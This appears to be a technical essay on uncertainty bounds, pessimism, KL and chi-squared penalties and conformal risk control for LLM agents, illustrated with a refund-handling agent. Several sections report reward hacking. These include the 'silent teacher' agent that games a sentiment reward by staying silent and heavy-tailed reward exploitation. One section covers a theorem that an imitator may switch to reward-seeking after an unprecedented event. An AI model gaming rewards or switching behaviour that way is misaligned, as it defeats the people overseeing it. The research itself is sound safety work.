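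A false reply can also be entirely predictable. "Delivered undamaged" is an ordinary tracking note, so it causes little surprise and may raise the agent's confidence in refusing a valid claim. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a model with 3 billion parameters. They looked only at questions that the model answered wrongly both with and without tools. After training to use web search, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.88 to 0.95 on one set of factual questions. After training to run code, it fell from 0.97 to 0.89 on a set of mathematics problems. They attribute the difference to the noise in search results and the exact feedback from running a program.

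Interaction also changes what the agent should be uncertain about. Suppose half of all breakage claims are genuine, and a photograph gives the right verdict 90% of the time whether or not the claim is genuine. Looking at the photograph reduces the uncertainty about the claim from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. But the sum above never shrinks as turns are added, because no entropy term is negative. It measures how unpredictable the whole conversation is, and asking for a photograph makes the conversation less predictable while making the payment safer.

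Averaging the uncertainty scores over steps doesn't solve this. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 at its first step, asks for a photograph that resolves its uncertainty, and scores 0.1 at each of the next two steps. Another scores 0.3 at every step and pays without asking. The averages are 0.37 and 0.30, so the agent that paid without asking looks safer. On τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues found that the average uncertainty of an agent's actions barely separated successful runs from failed ones. On the telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply toward the end of failed runs than successful ones.

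They identify four challenges for agents: choosing an estimator, handling content from outside sources, modeling how interaction reduces uncertainty, and finding data detailed enough to test the results. Only 4 of the 44 benchmarks they reviewed grade every turn. They also ask that a good measure assign lower uncertainty, on average, to runs with higher rewards, which is a weaker requirement than pessimism needs. A score in arbitrary units could satisfy it without bounding the value of any run.

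### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Many of these scores are poorly calibrated in practice, but calibrating them would not make them lower bounds on value. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step task that succeeds only if both steps do. Suppose both steps succeed when a single coin toss lands heads and fail otherwise. A confidence of 50% at each step is then perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each step still succeeds half the time and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

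The range of possible values for the chance that every step is right widens as runs get longer. If each of fifty steps is right 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are right depends on whether the errors are concentrated in a few runs or spread across many.

| Relation between errors | Chance that all fifty steps are right |
|---|---|
| All errors occur in the same runs | 98% |
| Errors are independent | 36% |
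| No two errors occur in the same run | 0% |

All three rows are consistent with calibration at each step. The only lower bound that holds regardless of how the errors are related is 1 − 50 × 0.02 = 0.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. They counted a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For a model with 9 billion parameters, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs had no wrong step by then. At step 50, the figures were 14% and 27%. Multiplying gave too low a number because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

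Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can still overestimate the success rate of a whole chain, because each stated confidence may exceed the true success rate. In chains of four mathematics problems answered in one shared context, this excess raised the product by 0.47 on average. The correlation between errors offset only 0.05 of that, so the stated product was far above the actual success rate.

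The probability that every step is right is exactly the product of each step's probability of being right given that all earlier steps were right. But only runs with no earlier errors provide data for estimating a later step's probability. If each step has a conditional success rate of 98%, about 149 of 400 runs reach step 50 without an error.

All these products also assume that the agent can't repair a wrong step. If a step instead counted as right whenever success was still possible after it, calibrated steps would no longer produce the zero in the coin example. But labeling steps this way requires knowing in which situations the agent can still succeed, and that is close to the quantity the agent was trying to estimate.

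### What happens when the agent picks the highest score

Suppose each of 100 options has a lower bound that is correct with probability 95%, and the errors are independent. The probability that at least one bound is too high is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. If the options all have the same true value, the highest bound is too high whenever any bound is, so a rule that picks the option with the highest bound will rely on an invalid bound about 99.4% of the time.

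When the options really differ, a good one may win on merit, but lucky errors still help. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much the best of K measured scores overstates the winner's true value on average. Write s for the standard deviation of the options' true values and e for that of their independent measurement errors. If both are normally distributed, the overstatement is

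$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. With e = 0.10 and s = 0.05, it is 0.09 for 4 options, 0.16 for 16 and 0.22 for 100. Subtracting the same penalty from every score lowers these figures but doesn't change which option wins.

Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions, which was reused in every round. The final instruction's test score exceeded its accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

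Selection can occur with a single option too. Suppose a proposed change is harmful by one standard deviation of the measurement error. It will look beneficial 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured effect will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. An agent that acts whenever its score passes a threshold selects its actions in the same way.

Errors that all options share cancel in the differences between scores, as *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) explains, so they don't affect the choice between those options. But they do matter when the agent can instead pass the case to a clerk. If every possible refund action scores 0.2 too high and the clerk's success rate is known, the agent will keep cases that it should hand over.

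Calibration gives some protection. If the options are independent draws from the population on which calibration was checked, the highest-scoring options succeed as often as their scores indicate. But checks usually report an average error, while the agent picks the options with the most extreme scores. Suppose 1% of a model's proposals score 0.99 but succeed only half the time, while the other 99% score lower and are perfectly calibrated. The average calibration error is then about 0.005, which looks excellent. Yet an agent that picks the highest-scoring of 100 proposals will choose one of the overconfident ones 63% of the time.

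Better data handling may not remove this kind of error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable, calibrated and trained on randomized data, but has the wrong functional form. The treatment it ranks highest has a true benefit of zero, and the model can overstate that benefit by an arbitrarily large amount even when the analyst uses sample splitting. The cause is a failure of realizability, which appears when optimization selects treatments where the model fits badly.

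### Repairs, and what each one bounds

When outcomes are observed, making many bounds hold at once widens their margins surprisingly little. With 400 independent outcomes per option, dividing the permitted 5% failure probability among 100 options raises Hoeffding's margin from 0.06 to 0.10, and dividing it among a million raises it to 0.15. The bounds hold even if the options' errors are correlated, so a shop can test 100 versions of its agent on the same 400 cases, though it still needs 400 results for each version.

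A developer can also choose an agent first and test it afterwards. The chosen agent's success rate on 64 fresh cases, minus 0.15, is a valid 95% lower bound on its true success rate, however biased the selection was. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The test doesn't show whether a better agent was available. In Hu and Tang's experiments, choosing on half the data and confirming on the other half gave no better results over whole runs than keeping whatever scored best.

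For long tasks, testing whole runs usually takes far fewer runs than certifying each step. To guarantee a 90% success rate over fifty steps, however the errors are related, each step's error rate must be at most 0.2%. Showing this for all fifty steps at once, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,450 runs without an error. Testing the final outcome gives the same guarantee after 29 successes in a row. Step certificates would help locate a fault, but they aren't needed to bound the success rate.

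A shop that checks its results every day faces another kind of selection, because it may stop on a lucky day. Lin and colleagues recommend *e-values* for this purpose. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim under test is true. To test the claim that an agent succeeds at most 80% of the time, the shop can start with a total of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after every success, and halve it after every failure. At a success rate of exactly 80%, each case leaves the expected total unchanged, since 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If the claim is true, the probability that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the shop checks. An unbroken run of 26 successes from the start is enough to reach 20. *Confidence sequences* apply the same idea to confidence intervals, so that their stated coverage holds for all times at once.

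These methods work for a fixed agent handling one case after another. Within a single conversation, the agent's actions influence the evidence it will see, and Lin and colleagues describe constructing valid e-values for such trajectories as an open problem. No one has yet bounded the calibration error of a product of step confidences either. A developer can instead fit a predictor to completed runs and check it separately at each stage of the conversation, if enough runs reach that stage. Conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets with a stated error rate, also depends on labeled cases that resemble the new ones.

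Except for the step certificates, these repairs bound an agent's success rate over a population of cases. Pessimism over actions requires a bound for each action in each situation, but a new conversation has no outcomes of its own from which to calculate one. The shop can get closer by pooling cases into fixed categories. With 20 categories and five procedures, it would need 400 outcomes for each of the 100 combinations to get the margin of 0.10 calculated above. Each bound would then describe the average case in a category. If the agent also uses its confidence score to choose which cases in a category to pay, the shop needs outcomes for cases chosen that way.

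## Whether staying close to the base model does the work of pessimism

Few developers can collect 400 outcomes for every procedure in every category of case. Post-training often uses a cheaper kind of caution, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the base model. The penalty is based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

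This is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new policy π and the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ give to the new policy's own responses. (In practice $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has often had some training on worked examples already.) If the base model asks for a photograph 90% of the time and pays at once 10% of the time, a policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.51 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Training then maximizes

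$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and β is the weight of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations usually add the score at the end of a response but spread the penalty over its tokens.

### The case for the KL penalty

The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$. A response that the base model never gives therefore still has zero probability, however high its score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a statistical reason to want this, which is that the policy stays near the responses used to train the reward model. In that respect the penalty resembles pessimism.

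Some experiments are consistent with the KL penalty being a partial substitute for pessimism. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it, while policies trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without it.

Other results are less favorable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score well with a judge model, using penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar *reward hacking* (high scores for behavior the developer doesn't want) at every weight. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers now leave the penalty out.

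The penalty also doesn't depend on outcomes. Even in the shop whose payment system pays every refund twice, the refund call incurs almost no penalty, because the base model assigns it a high probability there too. Observing a thousand successes with a response that is rare under the base model would not reduce its penalty either.

### What the logarithm lets through

The KL penalty for switching entirely to one response is 6.9 nats if the base model gives that response once in 1,000 times, and 13.8 nats if it gives it once in a million times. The penalty only doubles, but if the reward model learned from the base model's samples, a confidence margin would be about 32 times as wide for the rarer response, because those samples would contain a thousand times fewer examples of it.

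Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalizing the ratio itself. Up to constants, their *chi-squared* penalty is β times

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

the same average ratio that measured coverage in the best-of-N results.

Suppose the refund agent handles two kinds of case, with two possible responses in each. In the first, the base model gives each response half the time, and the reward model correctly scores one of them 0.2 higher. In the second, the base model asks for a photograph 99.9% of the time and refunds double the price 0.1% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the photograph request at 0.5, but it scores the double refund at 1 when its true value is 0. The developer has to use one β for both kinds of case.

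| Penalty | β | Probability of the better response (base model: 50%) | Probability of a double refund (base model: 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 | 98% | 96% |
| KL | 0.28 | 67% | 0.6% |
| Chi-squared | 0.05 | 100% | 0.6% |

A KL penalty strong enough to prevent the double refunds also prevents most of the improvement in the first kind of case. More generally, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response about $e^{20}$, or 485 million, times as likely as it was under the base model. Huang and colleagues show that their penalty limits this factor to about 21, up to a constant.

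The logarithm in the KL divergence lets a policy make rare responses much more likely while staying close to the base model, and this is a bigger problem when scores are unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward errors with a *heavy tail*, where extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose responses that score 1,000 by mistake have a base probability of one in a million. A policy that gives them 1% of the time raises the average score by 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats. If the mistaken scores are a million and their base probability is $10^{-12}$, the same gain takes less than 0.0002 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy tail, some policy always reaches any chosen average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, without being more useful than the base model. This cannot happen with bounded scores,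 and the open-source reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

### Why the ratio yields a lower bound

Let ε² again be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's samples. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the responses of another policy π is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$. For any positive β, that is no more than $\beta C^\pi+\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, so

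$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta C^{\pi}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximizing the score minus the chi-squared penalty means choosing the policy with the highest lower bound, and the one-step proof of pessimism applies. With the best β, the shortfall against a comparator policy c is at most $2\sqrt{C^{c}\varepsilon^2}$. If ε is 0.05 and the comparator always gives a response that the base model gives half the time, the shortfall is at most 0.14. If the base model gives that response only 1% of the time, the upper bound on the shortfall is 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

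A KL penalty needs a far larger weight than a chi-squared penalty to cancel the same error. To cancel an error of 1 on a response that the base model gives a probability of one in 10,000, the weight β must be at least 0.11 for KL and 0.0001 for chi-squared.

Huang and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee without a separate reward model. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy directly on pairs of responses that people have compared. With n comparisons, its shortfall is at most of order

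$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{c}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $V_{\max}$ bounds the range of rewards that the candidate policies imply. The exponential factor is about 7 for rewards up to 1 and 22,000 for rewards up to 5. The base model must have generated the compared responses, and the policy class must contain the best policy for the penalized objective. People's choices must follow a standard formula based on the difference in reward. For preferences that don't come from any reward function, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

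They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries and had GPT-4o compare them with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row shows the usual settings, where the difference is within the noise. The chi-squared penalty mainly protected against training too long or setting β too low.

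A KL penalty can still be part of a proof if something else supplies the pessimism. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract an uncertainty margin from the estimated reward and keep the KL penalty. The amount of data needed then grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted loss, and the data has to cover only the best policy. For penalties with more curvature, such as chi-squared, they need neither the margin nor the coverage. But they measure loss on the penalized objective, which also penalizes the comparator policy for departing from the base model, so an agent that ignores an excellent but rare procedure may show almost no loss.

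### Penalties over many steps

A small change in one action can lead an agent to quite different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the new policy and the base policy encounter. Let r be the correlation between the imperfect reward and the true one under the base policy. If the policy improves the imperfect reward by g standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

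$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.5 when the divergence is 1. When the divergence is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a bound in general.

In the simulator of insulin treatment, the base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands) and a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4. Penalizing states and actions together gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared, so adding states to the penalty made much more difference than the choice of divergence. In a pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states scored highest. For single chatbot responses, penalizing actions is the same as penalizing states, and chi-squared scored slightly higher (16.94) than KL (16.81) and the base policy (16.37).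 The result for each penalty is from its best weight, which a developer without access to the true reward would have to guess.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between actions and states to matter for language-model agents that use tools. But if a refund agent's state is the whole conversation, the curse of horizon returns. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 steps adds 4.8 nats to the KL divergence, but the ratios multiply to 117 in the chi-squared penalty. A penalty strong enough for the guarantee to hold may limit how much the agent can improve on long tasks.

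### When the base model is only an imitation

The base model, which has so far served as the standard of safe behavior, is an imperfect copy of people's behavior. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask what a KL penalty toward such a model guarantees about how closely an agent's behavior matches people's.

Suppose the clerks never refund an order without looking it up, and the base model does so 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence of the clerks' policy from the base model is then 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the base model exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the clerks, because it sometimes does something they never do. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies close to a third need not be close to each other. Training a model to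 predict people's text makes the clerks' divergence from the base model small, but this does not limit the agent's divergence from the clerks.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that has watched trusted people act. The argument has four steps.

1. The imitator considers every rule that a computer program could follow. A rule whose program is L bits long gets a prior weight of $2^{-L}$, and the imitator predicts with a weighted average of all the rules, updated on the record.
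2. Take any rule, and a simple event that has never happened, such as the shop's ten-millionth case. Another rule acts identically until that event and then pursues near-maximal reward. Its program needs Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward, the level of reward to aim for and a search for a policy that reaches it.
3. Both rules have made the same predictions so far, so no record could have favored one over the other. The second rule still has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
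4. The same holds for every rule. When the event occurs, at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the imitator's prediction goes to pursuing reward, so a policy that does this from then on has a KL divergence of at most Δ ln 2 nats.

This limit doesn't depend on how long the agent acts. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the total KL divergence would be at most 693 nats, an average of less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions. An agent could imitate people until the event and use all of the permitted divergence afterwards.

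More training data barely helps. As the record grows, some simple events are no longer unprecedented, so the simplest unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They don't conclude that KL is a bad choice of divergence. With KL, an action that is impossible under the base model at least stays impossible. If a developer instead caps the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent and the base model assign to any set of actions, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the base model copies people perfectly.

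The point about the triangle inequality needs no special assumptions, but the theorem relies on Solomonoff induction, the idealized form of prediction in step 1, which no computer can carry out exactly. A language model is trained by gradient descent and may not keep that much probability on every simple change of behavior. The danger also depends on whether the agent can find a policy with near-maximal reward and whether such a policy is harmful.

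### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. It served as the base model for an agent playing a teacher and also generated a simulated student's replies. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of those scores over a 256-token transcript.

With a fixed penalty per token, the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy rewarding enough to outweigh the penalty. The researchers therefore built into the policy a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They ran three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

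The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silence from the teacher tends to produce silence from the student. They used most of their allowed divergence from the base model in the first few turns, and continuing the pattern after that added very little. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more replies into the transcript. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's to the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agents' 84.7% of the time.

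A policy that always does something the base model would do in only one of 22,000 conversations has a divergence of about 10 nats from that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them, though nobody measured the distance to the humans. When they doubled the length of the transcripts but kept the same total limit on divergence, the allowed average per token halved, yet silence was about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with a limit of 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent behaves like its base model.

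The experiment supports the claim that a learner can steer an imitator into simple behavior that people rarely show, with only a small KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish that the most rewarding behavior is usually simple. The experiment also includes no unprecedented event. The later experiments with KL weights and pessimistic reward models tested whether the penalty prevents reward hacking, not whether agents switch behavior after something new happens.

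### An imitator that withholds probability

Cohen and colleagues' alternative applies pessimism to the base model itself. At each step, the imitator ranks all rules by their current weight and keeps a rule as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that rule and those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the plausible rules gives it.

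Suppose three rules are plausible for the clerks' next move.

| Action | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a photograph | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Pay at once | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 0.65. The imitator uses the missing 0.35 as its probability of asking a person what to do.

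If the clerks' true rule is in the set, the pessimistic imitator gives each action at most the probability that the clerks give it. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the clerks. So if the clerks would never refund without looking up the order, the agent can't either. The true rule stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if the class contains the rule and α is below δ times the rule's prior weight.

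To meet that proviso with δ = 5%, α would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³ if the clerks' rule took a program of 1,000 bits. Almost any rule that the record had not ruled out would then count as plausible, and the agent would ask for help at nearly every new turn until the record had eliminated most of them. No one can compute the weights of all programs, or of all the neural networks that fit a pretraining corpus. A developer might use several trained models instead, but the minimum protects against an action only if at least one model gives it a probability no higher than the clerks do. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

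### When staying inside the data is enough

In some experiments, staying within the logged data accounted for nearly all of an agent's performance. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. For many of these agents, they replaced the rewards in the log with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. On a log from a simulated hopping robot, a pessimistic algorithm often learned to hop well despite the wrong rewards, sometimes better than with the correct ones.

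Li and colleagues explain this first by what they call a survival instinct, which means that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm avoids actions that lead, even much later, to situations missing from the log. They prove that the learned policy approximately maximizes whatever reward the log contains, subject to staying within the data. Second, the data has what they call a positive bias, which means that the policies able to stay within it are good ones. The hopper's recordings stopped whenever it fell, so a policy had to keep the hopper upright to stay within the data.

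A refund log could have this bias if a supervisor took over every conversation heading for a wrong payment and logging stopped at the takeover. A pessimistic learner would treat the missing continuation as the worst possible outcome and avoid the step that led to it, even if every reward in the log were zero. An imitator would repeat that step as often as the clerks took it. So would a policy trained with a KL penalty, because when the reward is constant, the best policy under that penalty is the base model.

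The effect depended on the data. With wrong rewards, the pessimistic algorithms generally did worse on logs that mixed many behavior policies, because an agent could stay within such data in many ways. When they were trained with wrong rewards on recordings of a simulated running robot, which all had the same length, they did at best about as well as imitation in most cases. Li and colleagues also warn that even correct rewards would not produce the right behavior if the log is biased against what the user wants.

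Pretraining text probably lacks the helpful kind of bias. It includes fraud, bad advice and fictional swindlers, so a conversation can plausibly continue in many harmful ways. Failures also don't cut the record short, since a wrong refund may well produce a longer thread than a correct one. A language model gives some probability to almost any continuation, so the data has no clear edge for an agent to avoid. Worked examples that a developer has filtered for success are more likely to have the helpful bias.

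The nearest parallel in language models comes from training on random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the benchmark, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so it may have seen the questions before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training mainly triggers recall of memorized answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model received identical responses and random rewards, but the outcomes differed. What a model has already learned matters in these studies, but none of them involves pessimism,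 and recalling memorized answers wouldn't help an agent with a new customer.

Li and colleagues suggest estimating the bias of a log by training on it three times, with zero, random and negated rewards. The estimate is the best achievable return divided by the gap between that return and the worst of the three results. If the best achievable success rate is 90%, a worst result of 60% gives an estimate of 3, and a worst result of 87% gives 30. A developer could do this with trajectories recorded in a test copy of the shop. Pretraining text can't be checked this way because it seldom records outcomes.

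## Guarantees from calibration data and from asking for help

A few hundred cases with known outcomes can support a guarantee about how often an agent goes wrong, though they can't establish the value of every action in every situation. Methods built on such cases don't need to assume realizability or Bellman completeness. Other methods still assume a form of realizability and let the agent ask someone for help.

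### A threshold from nine cases

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a stated probability. The *split* version needs labeled cases that were not used to train the model. Suppose clerks at the refund shop have labeled nine past cases with the right next action. For each case, the developer records 1 minus the model's confidence in that action. The nine scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90.

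If the shop accepts missing the right action in a share ε = 20% of cases, the threshold is the score with rank

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil=\lceil 10\times 0.8\rceil=8,$$

which is 0.60. In a new case, the set contains every action to which the model gives a confidence of at least 0.40. With confidences of 0.50 for asking for a photograph, 0.42 for paying and 0.08 for refusing, the set contains the photograph and the payment.

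The proof assumes only that the ten cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 10, so it is among the lowest eight with probability 80%. The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets. But nine calibration cases can't support a miss rate below 10%, and a miss rate of 5% requires at least 19.

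### A robot that asks

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used such sets to decide when a robot should act alone. In their system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model's probabilities for the five answer letters are used as confidences. If the set contains exactly one step, the robot takes it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. As long as the person chooses correctly, the robot picks a wrong step only when the right one is missing from the set, so the failure rate is no higher than the miss rate.

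The basic guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so a shop that calibrates once might draw a set that leaves its success rate below the target. Ren and colleagues therefore collect 400 cases and set the miss rate at about 11% instead of 15%, which gives 99% confidence that the success rate is at least 85%.

For tasks with several steps, calibration treats the whole task as one case and scores it by the model's lowest confidence in a right action at any step. If those confidences are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.45, the task's score is 0.45. When the robot applies the resulting threshold at every step, its sets include every right action in at least the promised share of tasks. This avoids the problem of combining calibrated steps, because the guarantee covers the whole task and doesn't multiply step probabilities. It also accounts for the robot's influence on what it sees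 next. The calibration sequences assume that every earlier action was right, and a robot with reliable help meets that assumption until one of its sets leaves out the right action.

The guarantee held in tests, but the robots often asked for help. When a robot arm sorted food on a table with a target of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover dropping things. When GPT-3.5 replaced the original model, the robot still chose a correct plan 87% of the time, but the share of cases that needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

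A refund shop would need a few hundred conversations with a right action marked at every step. Preparing similar data for 400 simulated tasks took Ren and colleagues about four hours. The shop would also need clerks who can recognize the right action when asked, which they may not be able to do if the customer is lying.

### Abstaining to meet an error target

*Conformal risk control* extends the idea from missed options to other losses, such as harmful actions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies models that answer only when a score passes a calibrated threshold and abstain otherwise. The aim is an error rate of at most α among the answers given. If the model's overall error rate μ is higher than that, any valid method must abstain on at least a share

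$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of cases. An agent that gets 24% of refunds wrong, with a target of 10%, must hand over at least 15.6% of them. It reaches that minimum only if every case it hands over is one it would have got wrong. With an uninformative score, it has to abstain on everything.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply risk control to agents that operate a phone. A separate model gives each proposed tap or text entry a risk score s, and the agent executes the action only if s is at most τ. The developer picks the largest τ for which

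$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\,\mathbf 1\{s_i\le\tau\}\Big)\le\alpha,$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if calibration action i is harmful and 0 otherwise. The extra 1 allows for the next action being harmful. With 999 calibration actions and a budget of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones.

The formula for this budget keeps harmful executed actions below 1% of all proposed actions, including the blocked ones, although Feng and colleagues describe it as 1% of the actions the agent takes on its own. If the agent executes only half of its proposals, up to 2% of the executed actions may be harmful. A limit of 1% per action also allows some harm in up to 20% of tasks with 20 actions each.

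Feng and colleagues tested the controller on 150 tasks designed to tempt agents into harm. The harm rate was 4.37% with the controller and 3.58% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without one. The controller was much better at deciding when to step in, handling 79.8% of tasks correctly compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM. Its rate of needless interventions was 19.2% on these tasks and 0.42% on 150 harmless ones. The test was demanding because the tasks were written independently of the calibration data, but this also means that exchangeability fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

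Calibrating whole trajectories avoids the sum over actions. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines the risk scores of an agent's steps into one score for the trajectory and calibrates a rule for when to accept the trajectory and when to intervene. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes how to get a guarantee for a complete procedure from separate checks at each stage as an open question.

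### Right on average, wrong for some customers

Suppose 90% of the shop's cases are ordinary and 10% involve stolen accounts. If the sets always contain the right action in ordinary cases but never in stolen-account cases, the miss rate is exactly 10%, so the guarantee holds even though the agent fails every customer whose account was stolen. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact validity for each kind of case is generally impossible with finite data. The shop can calibrate separately on stolen accounts, but only if it can recognize them before the agent acts. So an average guarantee can't replace the bound for each action that pessimism requires.

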